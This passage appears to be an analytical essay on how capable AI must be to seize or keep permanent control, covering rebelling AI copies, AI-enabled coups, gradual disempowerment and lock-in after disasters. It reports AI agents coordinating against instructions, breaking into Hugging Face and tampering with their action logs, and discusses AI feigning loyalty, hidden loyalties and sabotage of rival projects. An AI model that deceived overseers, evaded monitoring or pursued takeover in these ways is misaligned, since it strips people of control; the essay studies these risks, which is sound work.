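The last two rows are the better guide, because Karnofsky's method gives an odd result when training takes little compute. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) relays a statement by Anthropic that most of its frontier models used no more than 10^26 FLOP. By Karnofsky's method, a human-level system trained with that little compute would have a smaller initial population, even though more companies could afford to make one. The size of that population actually depends on how many chips are available once the system exists.

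So with current figures, the initial population of AI copies is probably in the millions. Seven million is more than three times the staff of the world's largest employer but only about 0.14 per cent of the working-age population, so people would still far outnumber the copies. But the number of copies could grow quickly. Epoch AI finds that the computing used for frontier training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, it would go from Grok 4's level to 10^30 FLOP in under five years. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives an upper bound of nearly 2 billion for the AI agents that could soon exist worldwide, if they run on cheap models.

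Those agents would not be human-level workers, and neither are the best current models. Hong (2026) tried six models on Epoch AI's own work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. The table therefore shows how many human-level workers there would be if such workers existed and cost about as much to run as today's models.

Even millions of capable copies of an AI might make a poor army, since they would all have the same weaknesses. They might also duplicate one another's work, and Chan and colleagues note that a huge number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius. But copies that share flaws may also share goals, which would help them in a takeover just as it would help human rebels.

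The copies would also start out on hardware that people own and can unplug. In July 2026, OpenAI ran roughly 1,200 agents on cybersecurity tests, each supposedly isolated from the others. As Chan and colleagues recount, the agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of their actions. This is good evidence that copies can cooperate against instructions without being superintelligent, but not that they could keep running after their owner had decided to switch them off. Karnofsky answers that people might not know which machines to switch off, or might not dare to attack a well-armed base, just as they hesitate to attack some small countries. But a base also needs electricity and spare parts, and until AI systems can supply these themselves, they depend on people who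 may stop cooperating.

Those people would have AI too. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. If 480,000 chips can run seven million AI workers, all the world's AI chips could have run very roughly 100 to 160 million, and a rebellion by one company's model would have begun with a small part of them.

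Karnofsky replies that this balance of power helps only if the other AI systems stay on the human side. If systems all over the world cooperated, including the ones people were counting on for defence, the outcome would depend on how the total number and resources of AIs compared with those of humans. Karnofsky thinks this cooperation is reasonably likely if companies build their systems in similar ways. But systems from rival companies might have different goals, and one might gain more by reporting a plot than by joining it. The argument from numbers is much weaker if only one company's model rebels.

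Karnofsky expects some warning signs but doubts that people would act on them in time, since would-be rebels often stay quiet until they see a chance to win. But people would have an unusually strong reason to unite against an AI takeover, because almost nobody would gain from it, whereas many people stand to gain when a revolution brings down a government.

### Only the abilities a takeover requires

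Sotala argues that a single AI could take over the world with only the capabilities crucial for a takeover, even if it were hopeless at everything else. Researchers worry about superintelligence because it would, by assumption, have every mental ability needed to take over, but anyone watching only for general superiority would miss the more limited AI. The argument also addresses the objection that superintelligence makes no sense because intelligence is not a single scale, since an AI would have to lead only on the scales that matter for a takeover.

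Uneven ability of this kind is quite likely. Chan and colleagues say that AI could become superhuman in fields such as mathematics and cybersecurity long before it does so in general, which they find hopeful because society would have more time to respond. If Sotala is right, this is good news only if the early fields are not the ones needed for a takeover.

Sotala looked mainly at manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare, all of which could do major damage. An AI with a deadly pathogen can kill people, but it can use the pathogen to run a country only by threatening to release it, and that threat weakens once people have a vaccine. Vaccinating them might take a while because, as Chan and colleagues point out, a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to one person after another.

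Human coups show that gaining power is different from keeping it. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of very advanced AI, counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. Some succeeded with just a few battalions, because the plotters kept the rest of the army from intervening. Plotters often win by making their success look inevitable, so that nobody wants to be the last to resist. To stay in power, they then need soldiers to follow orders, officials to collect taxes and workers to turn up. An AI that was brilliant at hacking and deception might seize a capital overnight but be unable to run basic services such as its water supply.

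| Ability | Use in gaining power | Use in keeping it |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Seizing or disabling weapons and communications | Watching opponents and sabotaging rival AI, until people replace or disconnect their machines |
| Persuasion | Recruiting helpers and making victory look certain | Keeping helpers loyal, which is harder once they know what they are serving |
| Biological weapons | Threatening or killing opponents | Deterring attack, until people have defences |
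| Strategy | Choosing the moment and the target | Outwitting opponents who learn from each failure |
| Administration and production | Of little use in a quick seizure | Supplying power, repairs, chips and, if people are to live, food |
| AI research | Making copies cheaper or more capable | Staying ahead of rivals and making up for other weaknesses |

Many entries in the table apply to both gaining and keeping power, but administration and production apply almost entirely to keeping it. They require adequate skill at many jobs, most of which ordinary people already do well enough. An AI might therefore need to be superhuman at one or two things to gain power and roughly human-level at nearly everything to keep it, which is a lower requirement than broadly superhuman ability.

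Roughly human ability may still be too little, because opponents will look for whatever the AI does worst. A government staffed by people of ordinary ability survives partly because its enemies are ordinary too, and because most citizens prefer it to chaos. An AI ruler would face the best people in every field, and many of them would have their own AI systems and good reason to hate it. It could keep control with mediocre abilities only if it had already taken away most of its opponents' means of fighting.

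In one of Sotala's scenarios, an AI takes control quietly. Google follows a strategy AI's advice on which products to launch, and the advice is so good that the company becomes too powerful for anyone to stop. Meanwhile, code that the AI has written, and that no person fully understands, sabotages other people's AI projects until Google dominates the world. In this story, the same skills serve to gain power and to keep it, because sabotaging rival projects also prevents a stronger AI from emerging as a challenger. But the AI never has to escape, and it has Google's money, staff and legal standing from the start. It would have a much harder time if it had escaped and were running on rented servers.

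### Human allies

Even a dictator depends on soldiers to fire when ordered and officials to carry out instructions, and if enough of them refuse, the government falls. Forethought argues that advanced AI would remove this limit by replacing these people with systems that obey one person or a small group.

Suppose a head of state is buying robot soldiers during a stand-off with a rival power. As commander-in-chief, the leader can reasonably insist on their obedience. The designers train the robots to obey both the law and the leader but, in the rush, never settle which comes first. Later the leader orders the robots to surround the legislature, and there are no conscripts or officers who might back out or refuse. If workers strike, AI can do their jobs, and the leader can eventually use it to replace even the friends who helped with the coup.

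Plotters might also use AI with hidden loyalties. The head of an AI company could order its AI systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to that one person, and each generation could pass the loyalty on until it reached the systems that run an army. Or a few people could keep the best AI for themselves and use it to hack the army's machines, or to design and build a private force before anyone noticed.

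AI can be less capable when people use it to take control, because they supply what an AI working alone would find hardest to get. The AI copies in Karnofsky's scenario have to steal computers, hide from their owners and find people willing to help them. A president's AI systems already have chips, buildings, weapons and permission to use them, and they don't need to want power themselves. A robot that replaces a soldier has to fight about as well as a soldier and be more obedient. Chan and colleagues write that automating key state functions could reduce the human support that people need to seize or consolidate power.

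The minimum ability required is still above human level, though. Forethought's report is about AI that surpasses top human experts in fields that matter for seizing power, such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking, and that can also do physical work. Among the coups it describes, one by a leader whose robots openly obey requires the least AI ability. AI with hidden loyalties has to get past auditors, who may have capable AI too. A small group trying to hack most of an army's machines at once needs a large lead over everyone defending those machines. A secret army would depend on AI that could do more weapons research in months than the rest of the world does in a decade.

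Armies can also protect themselves. Forethought recommends that they divide command of the machines among many officers, buy from several suppliers, train the systems to refuse illegal orders, and fit off-switches that do not depend on the AI's judgement. It expects military competition and emergencies to make armies less likely to take these precautions. It also points out that a coup could succeed without a fully automated army, since a few battalions have sometimes been enough.

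That reply addresses the coup itself but not the decades afterwards. A ruler who relied on human engineers, farmers and mechanics would have to keep them willing to work. Humanoid robots cost about $18 an hour to run, according to an estimate in Forethought's report, and mass production might bring this below $1. But the technology must get much better before robots can match people at all tasks. A coup in one country would also leave the others independent, some of them with nuclear weapons. Forethought suggests that very rapid AI progress could give the leading country extreme dominance over all other powers, so whoever seized that country could eventually control the world. By then the AI would be far above human level. AI of roughly human ability might therefore be enough for a national dictatorship, but permanent rule over the world would probably require much more capable AI.

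### Rule by a few people and rule by AI

Most of humanity would be disempowered whether a small group ruled through AI or an AI ruled by itself, and people who could never again affect how the world is run may not care much which it was. But human rulers need air and food, were once children, and probably want at least some other people to be alive. They also change their minds, quarrel with their heirs and die. An AI would not grow old, and it might have goals that have nothing to do with people.

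A leader's death may do less to end their rule than it used to. Forethought thinks that coup leaders could stay in power indefinitely by setting AI systems to preserve and pursue their goals far into the future. After such a leader died, the systems would still pursue those goals, and nobody alive would have the authority to revise them. The people living under these systems might find this hard to distinguish from rule by AI.

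Rule by human leaders could also turn into rule by an AI that could never have defeated humanity in a fight. Forethought considers leaders who stage a coup with AI that only pretends to be loyal. The coup might well succeed for a time, until the AI took power for itself. By then the leaders might have dismissed the soldiers, officials and allies who could have resisted, so the AI would have to overcome only a handful of people instead of a whole society.

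The two dangers also need different remedies. Training AI to obey its operators makes it less likely to seize power for itself, but a would-be dictator needs that same obedience. Forethought therefore treats coups as a risk whether or not developers learn to control their systems' goals.

### Lasting until stronger AI arrives

AI of human ability would only have to survive the early years, until it or a successor with the same goals became too strong for anyone to remove. The disagreement with people who think only broadly superhuman AI could keep control is therefore partly about how long that would take.

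Chan and colleagues have a model that gives a rough idea. They suppose that AI does all the work of AI research and that improvements come from software alone. Software efficiency doubles in the first 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 76 per cent as long as the one before, because better software adds to the workforce that improves it. Nine doublings would take

4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months.

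Nine doublings make the software about 500 times as efficient. If all the improvement went into running more copies, the chips that ran seven million AI workers could run about 3.6 billion. A new regime with a 50 per cent yearly risk of overthrow would have a 37 per cent chance of lasting 17 months. If the yearly risk were 10 per cent, the chance would be 86 per cent.

A rebel AI would probably need longer than the model suggests. The model leaves out any shortage of computing power for experiments, and frontier training runs can take three months or more. It also relies on historical estimates from three subfields of AI of how much extra research effort speeds up progress. For two of those subfields, the plausible range includes values so low that progress would slow down instead of accelerating. Above all, the model describes a leading company that has all its chips and is not under attack,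 while an AI that had openly rebelled might be working with stolen machines during a war.

The AI would also have to give its successor the same goals as its own, a problem its developers had failed to solve. It could put this off by modifying itself so that each copy needs less computing power, instead of designing a new mind. It could then run more copies, though they would not necessarily produce better ideas.

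A patient AI would avoid most of these troubles by working for its developer, letting the company pay for its improvement, and rebelling only once it was overwhelmingly strong. But then the AI that took over would be broadly superhuman, as the rival view predicts. For an AI of human ability to take control, it would need a reason to act early. Sotala suggests that an AI that expects a competitor to act first may prefer a small chance of success now to a smaller one later. In one of Sotala's scenarios, many such desperate systems attack, and people contain them only after catastrophic damage. An AI that acts early for this reason is also less likely to keep any control it gains.

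A coup by people is different, because a dictator who depended on AI would have strong reasons to protect it from interference and to give it more chips and better successors. Of the ways human-level AI might end up in permanent control, this seems the most likely to last, although people would start it.

Two kinds of evidence would help settle how long an early takeover could last. One is how fast AI research speeds up when AI systems do it with a fixed number of chips. The other is how long AI agents can keep control of computers while the owners are using their own AI to try to remove them.

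## The view that people could lose control gradually, with no takeover

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how humanity could lose its influence without anyone seizing power. In this scenario, companies, voters and officials give work and decisions to AI because it handles them better or more cheaply. Each handover makes sense to the people who make it, but together they could leave humanity with no say in its own future. An AI or a dictator that seizes power has to get through the years in which people can still fight back, whereas a gradual loss of influence may offer no obvious moment to resist.

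### Why institutions need people

Economies, cultures and states mostly serve human ends, and Kulveit and colleagues think this is partly because these systems cannot run without people. An employer who pays too little loses staff, and a government that angers everyone may run out of soldiers and taxpayers. If AI can do the work, people lose this leverage.

In the economy, people would lose wages and the jobs in which they decide what companies make and who gets hired. With less to spend, they would have less effect on what is profitable for companies to produce.

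In culture, AI would produce more and more of what people read and watch. Until now, ideas that kept their followers from working or raising children have tended to disappear. The Shakers, for example, a celibate Christian sect, have almost died out. AI systems could keep spreading an idea no matter how it affected the people who believed it.

A state needs taxes, soldiers and officials. David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, told the podcaster Rob Wiblin that liberal democracy is a historical "aberration" that emerged because states needed educated, free citizens to compete with other states.

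Suppose a government raises $100 billion a year, of which $70 billion comes from taxes on wages and $30 billion from taxes on profits. If half the country's workers strike for a month, the treasury loses

½ × $70 billion ÷ 12 ≈ $2.9 billion,

or nearly 3 per cent of its yearly income, even before counting the lost profits. Twenty years later, AI does most of the work. The government now raises $200 billion, with $190 billion coming from the profits of companies that run AI and only $10 billion from wages. The same strike costs it about $0.4 billion, or 0.2 per cent. Meanwhile, a company that pays a tenth of the profit taxes can threaten to move abroad and take $19 billion a year with it. The government can afford better pensions than ever, and may well pay them, but it no longer has to.

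Each system can then weaken people's control over the others. The companies ask for laws that let AI run more of the economy, and the government has good reason to agree. People who have lost their wages have less money for newspapers, unions and campaigns that might oppose those laws. AI-written news and entertainment make the arrangement seem normal, which makes the next law easier to pass.

Some governments already depend on income that does not come from their citizens' work, such as oil sales. Kulveit and colleagues use these "rentier states" as an example, and many of them are autocracies. Norway also sells a lot of oil, but it was a stable democracy before it found any and has remained one. So a government that needs its citizens less may keep serving them for decades. But Norway is a mild test, because it still needs Norwegians to do its work, and taxes on the rest of the economy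 pay for most of the government's spending.

### Active and passive loss of control

The International AI Safety Report, a review by a large group of experts, distinguishes active from passive loss of control. In active loss of control, as Uuk and colleagues summarise it, AI systems get around or oppose human oversight. In passive loss of control, people delegate important decisions to AI because they trust it or are under competitive pressure. Gradual disempowerment is mainly passive, though some of the AI systems involved might resist correction.

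*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) treats the speed of a loss of control as a separate question from whether it is active or passive. An active loss could be slow, if an AI quietly undermined its overseers for years, and a passive one could be fast, if a government handed its air defences to AI during one frightening week.

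Official definitions tend to fit active loss of control better. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which Barrett and colleagues quote, addresses people losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model. People who had been gradually disempowered might still be able to shut down any single model, but be unable to cope if all of them were shut down. The Safety Report's 2026 definition, quoted in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), covers AI operating outside anyone's control when regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". A society that found regaining control extremely costly but possible would meet this definition without being permanently disempowered.

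### How capable the AI would have to be

On this view, people could lose control once AI systems are good enough and cheap enough for employers and officials to prefer them to people in most of the roles that give people leverage, and once they are widely adopted in those roles. The systems would not need a shared plan, skill at war or deception, or the ability to outwit humanity.

That level is still demanding, because the roles include soldiers, police officers, electricians and farmers as well as office workers, so AI would need capable robots too. If AI could do nine-tenths of all jobs but the last tenth were essential, the people in that tenth could halt the economy by refusing to work. The minimum capability therefore depends more on the essential jobs that are hardest for AI than on the average job. Current AI has not reached it, since even the best models of late 2026 fell short of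 Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

People could lose some influence earlier. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) expect people to compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. If the humans on those teams mostly pass along whatever the AI produces, and the teams still win business, important work may stop reflecting human values while people are still nominally doing it.

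People could gradually lose control to AI that is not broadly superhuman, because AI that matches ordinary workers could replace most of them without matching the best. However, factories, courts and armies take years to reorganise, and AI would keep improving during that time. By the time it had replaced most people, it might be far more capable than the minimum needed to do so, and it would already have access to everything a takeover requires.

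### When people could no longer turn back

Sienicki and Sienicki point out that automation alone does not permanently disempower people, since they may still be able to take the decisions back. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux gives several reasons why people might be unable to do so. AI systems that were already in charge would have to agree to give power back. People might no longer have the skills to use it. And AI would be part of so many decisions that removing it would be very costly and complicated.

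Skills are the easiest of these to picture. Suppose a tax office has 1,000 human inspectors. Each year a tenth of those remaining leave, and AI takes over their work instead of new hires. If the office needs at least 300 inspectors to run without AI, it can return to human inspectors at any time in the first 11 years. In the twelfth year the number falls to about 280, and the office can no longer simply switch the AI off.

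There is some evidence that skills fade when people rely on AI. According to a summary by the German research centre DFKI, the 2026 Safety Report cites doctors who became less able to detect tumours after using AI assistance. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) models the process mathematically, assuming that people learn by practising and forget what they do not use. In the model, dependence on AI becomes irreversible beyond a critical threshold.

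*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents a related model in which each person's efforts to learn also add to what everyone knows. Accurate AI advice makes learning less worthwhile, so shared knowledge shrinks. The MIT Stone Center, which published the paper, explains that moderately accurate AI can leave people better off but very accurate AI leaves them worse off, and that knowledge has a tipping point. The harm comes from the accuracy of the advice, so it can happen even if the AI isn't misaligned.

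But whether a change is "irreversible" in these models depends on their assumptions. A government that wanted tax inspectors again could train them in a few years, perhaps using AI to teach them. Lost skills make going back slow, which matters most in an emergency. Going back would be impossible only if something kept preventing people who wanted to retrain from doing so.

Chin and colleagues describe control as a loop of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening. Voters could therefore fail to reverse course because AI-written news hid the problem, because every party offered the same AI-drafted policies, or because the machines that carry out the law ignored the election result. The last failure would be the hardest to repair, because misled voters can later learn the truth, but they cannot act on it if the police and the army are machines that no elected official can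 redirect.

Owners are in a similar position. Shareholders can dismiss a company's AI managers as long as courts enforce their orders, but the company may go bankrupt if its competitors keep their AI managers. Governments would probably be able to reverse course for the longest, because they can change the rules for all companies at once, provided they still have security forces that obey them and officials who understand the AI systems.

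### Owners, voters and honest advisers

Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, doubts that people would lose their economic power. Wages may disappear, he argues, but people will still own the land, companies and computers. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to those owners. If AI systems earn wages, competition among workers that are cheap to copy may push their pay down to the cost of running them, and governments can tax anything above that. Rich humans would still decide what AI produces, including most of its films and news. Davidson accepts that a few people might own nearly everything.

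One reply is that ownership depends on a state willing to enforce it. Unlike workers, people who live entirely on investments would have no wages to fall back on if they lost their property. Owners may also remain the legal owners but lose control over how their property is used. Britain's tax office is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the King does not decide how the government spends the money. The comparison partly counts against the gradual view, though, because English kings noticed that they were losing power, and Charles I fought a civil war over it and was executed.

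The most difficult question Davidson raises for the gradual view is why even the most powerful people would lose control. A few dozen people control the leading states and AI companies. If developers have learned to align AI, these people can ask truthful, superhuman advisers whether they are about to lose power, and they have every reason to listen. Davidson guesses that a future in which AI is technically aligned but all humans still lose power is a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

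Defenders of the gradual view reply that an institution's AI may serve the institution rather than the person nominally in charge. If a president tried to make every government system personally loyal, other officials and the public would resist because it would look like a coup. Leaders might also understand the danger and accept it. For example, a leader might accept a century of wealth and power in exchange for letting the AI do as it pleases afterward, which would put pressure on rivals to do the same.

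Good advice helps only people who want it. Sharma and colleagues found that users of Anthropic's Claude were more likely than usual to give positive ratings to conversations that risked distorting their beliefs, values or actions. Davidson sketches a world in which most people choose AI systems that play down long-term risks, and they treat warnings from everyone else as an attack on their status. This seems easier to imagine for the public than for a head of state with a good intelligence service.

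Davidson also argues that handing decisions to AI can be good, because people are often selfish and incompetent, and aligned AI might achieve what they want better than they could. Whether this counts as disempowerment depends on whether people can change their minds later. A patient who trusts a surgeon with one operation gives up little control, but would give up a great deal if the surgeon also decided on every later operation and could never be replaced.

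### Competition and resistance

Even a government that saw the danger might hesitate to slow down alone. Suppose a country insists that people make its important decisions, and its economy grows by 3 per cent a year while its rival's grows by 5 per cent. If the two economies start out equal, the rival's will be about twice as large after 36 years. A country that expects a war may find that unacceptable.

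Davidson thinks countries could agree to limits because only a few of them lead in AI, they deal with each other repeatedly, and AI could help them negotiate and check compliance. The reply is that they may all want an agreement but still disagree over who gives up what. Davidson's argument is also weaker if the AI helping to negotiate is misaligned.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that people will not passively accept a loss of control that takes decades. In Jedlička's view, scenarios of gradual disempowerment include the feedback that worsens the process but omit the feedback that would slow it. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Workers threatened today are often better educated and may be better at organising. Hollywood's writers have already gone on strike partly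 over AI. Jedlička also expects the United States, China and the European Union to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, which makes a uniform worldwide loss of control less likely.

But the machine-breakers lost, and Jedlička grants that their direct impact was often short-lived. The Hollywood strike hurt the studios because they still needed writers. People may become angriest about AI only after they have lost their jobs, when a strike would do employers little harm. Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI-equipped security forces to be able to hold off a revolution.

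These objections count more against the claim that every human would lose power than against the claim that most would. This gradual loss of control could easily stop with a small group of owners and officials still in charge. That outcome would resemble the result of an AI-enabled coup, though nobody would have had to plan it.

### Measuring human influence

If people lose control gradually, they need a way to measure how far the loss has gone. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) measure it through decisive coalitions, which are groups whose members can settle a decision if they agree. A decisive coalition is minimal if removing any member would make it no longer decisive. They propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and how many humans and AI systems they contain.

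A board of five that decides by majority vote has ten minimal coalitions, each with three members. If AI systems replace the human members one at a time, the number of all-human minimal coalitions changes as follows:

| AI members | All-human coalitions | Mixed coalitions | All-AI coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |

Suppose a committee has five human members, and any three can make a decision. There are ten possible groups of three. Replacing one human with an AI removes six of these all-human groups, although humans still hold four of the five seats. After three replacements, the remaining humans cannot decide anything without an AI's agreement.

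Counting seats doesn't capture what Moon and Boudreaux call agenda control, in which AI determines the options that people choose from. All five members could be human and still pick from a list that an AI had drawn up. In the model's end state, a single minimal coalition decides everything. That coalition could be a human dictator, so the end state means AI rule only if the coalition consists of AI. The mathematics alone also doesn't prove that people could never leave that state.

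Boudreaux suggests watching how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision each AI handles. A falling override rate could mean that people have stopped checking or that the AI is making fewer mistakes. Mixing some deliberately wrong recommendations with the real ones would be a better test of whether people are still checking.

Sharma and colleagues examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that a user might come to hold false beliefs, adopt Claude's value judgements or act against their own values. The most common severe problem, a risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, moderate or severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though the mix of users giving ratings may also have changed. The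 study mostly measures potential harm to individuals. It provides little evidence about whether governments still need their citizens, and a society could score well on it while AI took over the economy.

Better evidence would come from checking whether governments that draw less of their revenue from wages also become less responsive to voters. The gradual view would gain support if they did, and if the change were largest where AI had replaced the most workers. It would lose support if wages shrank as a share of national income for many years while public services, fair elections and governments' power to regulate AI companies all remained intact.

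Attempts to reverse course would be even more informative. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making. A hospital or tax office could test this by running without AI for a week. If these tests kept succeeding as AI took on more of the work, the argument that people couldn't regain control would be much weaker. If they began to fail, the organisation would find out while it could still hire and train people.

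## The view that a recoverable disaster can still fix a bad future in place

A society can rebuild its cities, farms and factories after a disaster and still be permanently worse off. Suppose an AI system helps start an epidemic that kills twenty million people, and engineers then shut it down. To prevent another attack, the government lets its security service read every message and watch every laboratory. Twenty years later the economy is larger than before, but the security service still has those powers, along with AI that can enforce the government's orders without police officers. Most people have lost their say in the future, even though the AI that helped start the epidemic never controlled anything.

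People who hold this view can accept that killing millions takes a far less capable AI than ruling forever. But they think a disaster that the less capable AI could cause may still decide the long-term future. One AI can cause the disaster and another, built years later by different people, can make its consequences permanent, so only the later one has to be very capable.

### Why survival may not be enough

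Nick Beckstead's GiveWell blog post *The long-term significance of reducing global catastrophic risks* (2015) makes the general case that disasters short of extinction could also affect the very distant future. He was responding to people who thought that preventing extinction mattered overwhelmingly more for that future, because humanity would eventually recover from any lesser disaster. Beckstead argued that, for nearly every danger, an event that kills hundreds of millions of people is much more likely than one that kills everyone. He added that historians don't agree on what caused the scientific and social progress of the last few centuries, so nobody can be sure that it would resume after such an event.

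Beckstead compares humanity to a sapling whose owner has little experience growing them. If the sapling loses 40 per cent of its branches and survives, the owner still can't be confident that it will become a great redwood. He guessed that civilisation would be much more likely to recover fully from a disaster than not. But survivable disasters are so much more likely than extinction that even a modest chance of failing to recover could make them about as important as extinction for the long term.

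Beckstead said AI might be an exception, because a powerful AI with the wrong goals might be about as likely to kill everyone as to cause a lesser catastrophe. The argument is therefore weaker for AI than for pandemics or nuclear war.

The philosopher Toby Ord describes the same kind of danger with the term *existential risk factor*. This is something that raises the chance of an existential catastrophe, whether or not it could be one itself. Ord took the idea from public health, where researchers count deaths from each disease but also ask how many would be avoided if nobody smoked. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at about one in six, and thinks that removing the possibility of war between great powers might cut this by as much as a tenth:

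1/6 × 1/10 ≈ 1.7 percentage points.

Sotala applies similar reasoning to AI attacks that people contain. Such an attack could contribute to *global turbulence*, in which people challenge existing institutions and find it harder to cooperate or plan ahead. Another AI project might then fail even more disastrously. An AI with only a major strategic advantage, enough to kill ten million people, could therefore help cause a permanent outcome that it was too weak to impose itself.

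Vold and Harris (2021), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?*, also argue that AI is more likely to pose an existential risk indirectly than directly. Their example of an indirect risk is nuclear war, in which the explosions would probably not reach everyone but might leave so much land uninhabitable that the survivors ran out of essential resources over the following years. They assess the arguments without giving probabilities, so their work can't show how much more likely the indirect routes are.

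### How AI could make a result last

Few political arrangements have lasted long. Rulers die, their heirs want different things, rivals invade, and new technology changes who is strong. William MacAskill argues in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that advanced AI could weaken all of these causes of change.

Part of the argument comes from *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. Suppose that one government dominates the world and wants to keep its constitution for ever. As MacAskill summarises their method, the government would do four things:

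1. Train an artificial general intelligence to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal.
2. Put that system in charge of the country, or build all military and police machines to obey the constitution and consult the system in cases of doubt.
3. Store copies in many places, so that no single accident or attack can destroy them all.
4. Reload the original system from time to time, to check that the AI systems doing the enforcing haven't drifted from their goals as they learned.

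MacAskill compares the last step to bringing back the authors of the United States Constitution and asking them what they meant.

Finnveden and colleagues define lock-in as a large fall in uncertainty about how some feature of the world will turn out in the long run. A locked-in society can therefore keep changing. For example, a war that settled which of two countries would shape the rest of history would be a lock-in event, even if the winner later changed its system of government several times.

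All this requires far more capable AI than causing an epidemic does, and it requires developers to have learned how to give AI systems reliable goals. The argument therefore does not lower the minimum capability needed for permanent control. People who think that minimum is high could accept the whole argument, as long as they also accept that a disaster caused by less capable AI can affect who eventually gets control.

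The rulers also don't need the finished technology on the day of the disaster. MacAskill describes a government that can probably stay in power for 10 years. It uses that time to make another 20 years likely, then uses those 20 to make another 40 likely. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". In effect, the government's yearly risk of losing power keeps falling, as it must for any ruler to last.

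This idea is open to doubt because nobody has seen anything like it happen. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*, Holden Karnofsky names lock-in as one of the weakest parts of an argument that this century could shape societies for billions of years, and admits that the original case for it was not very thorough. MacAskill replies to a broader doubt, that the effects of anything short of extinction fade over time. He argues that an AI that took over would probably build its own civilisation. Anyone who thinks this would be bad for the long-term future already believes that one lasting civilisation can be worse than another, so they need a further reason to think it makes no lasting difference which humans end up in charge.

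### Emergency powers that governments keep

Governments often take extra powers in an emergency and sometimes give them back. Britain introduced identity cards in 1939 and abolished them in 1952, nearly seven years after the war ended. Germany's government suspended civil liberties the day after the Reichstag fire in 1933, and the decree stayed in force until the Allies defeated Germany in 1945.

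The case for such powers might be unusually strong after an AI disaster. If a single person with a capable model could start another epidemic, watching every laboratory might save millions of lives. Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* describes surveillance that societies need for protection from dangerous individuals, but that governments gradually turn to other purposes. Another scenario in the report begins when people accept a temporary surveillance state to prevent an AI takeover.

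As long as people run the surveillance, the result is not permanent, because officials can leak, soldiers can refuse orders, and a new leader can repeal the law. It can become permanent once AI enforces the rules and no outside power can intervene. Foreign armies ended the German decree, but a world government, or one country that dominated all the others, would face no such threat. Eventually it might not even need surveillance. MacAskill expects most future beings to be AI systems whose makers choose their goals, so a dictator could fill the world with AI citizens designed to be loyal.

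Martin rates lasting totalitarianism as fairly implausible, because totalitarian states are rare and a moderate drift towards authoritarian government, which people might later reverse, seems more likely. Martin describes these ratings as first impressions, and they cover totalitarianism in general rather than its chances after a disaster. The evidence that such states are rare also comes from a history in which every dictator needed human helpers.

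The outcome would depend heavily on how soon AI could replace the police. If a government has to ask its legislature to renew emergency powers every year, and the AI takes 15 years to build, legislators have about 15 chances to refuse. If the AI is ready within two years, they have one or two, while people are still frightened.

### A war that decides who controls advanced AI

In a survey of ways people could misuse AI, Martin considers war the biggest threat because new technology has so often done its damage through war. In one of the report's scenarios, the United States and China are in an arms race, with tension over Taiwan and over who will build AGI first. China invades Taiwan, and the war that follows does more damage than a nuclear war would. AI makes such a war more likely if each side believes that whoever falls behind will have no second chance.

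Most of humanity might survive a disaster but have to live with its lasting effects. Suppose a democracy is two years ahead of a dictatorship in AI, but a war destroys most of the democracy's data centres and leaves the dictatorship in the lead. MacAskill thinks even a small lead could become decisive if AI progress were fast enough, because the leader's abilities would grow faster and faster. The outcome would become permanent if the leader used its advantage to stop anyone else from catching up.

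The balance of power after a war could also become permanent without a single winner. If new technology made defence much easier than attack, every country could keep the territory it held when the fighting stopped. MacAskill suggests that this could extend to space. If nobody can capture a defended star system, the groups that are strongest when settlement begins might keep most of the galaxy.

But a war affects the long-term future only if it changes who ends up with the AI. If the dictatorship was going to win the race anyway, the war kills a great many people without making that outcome more likely. A war might also help the better side. A forecaster with no idea which side a war would favour would have to count its average long-term effect as zero. To expect a bad effect on average, they would need a reason to think that wars favour worse rulers. One possible reason is that war usually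 gives more power to armies and secretive officials, whichever country wins.

### Weaker cooperation before a later AI failure

Suppose the United States and China have agreed to inspect each other's largest AI projects. Then an epidemic kills millions, each government blames the other, and the inspections stop. Both countries hurry to build better AI, and six years later one of them loses control of a system that takes over the world.

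In this case the permanent step is the takeover, so the minimum AI ability needed for permanent control doesn't change. The epidemic makes it more likely that someone builds such an AI carelessly. If the chance of losing control is 10 per cent with inspections and 15 per cent without them, the epidemic has raised it by 5 percentage points.

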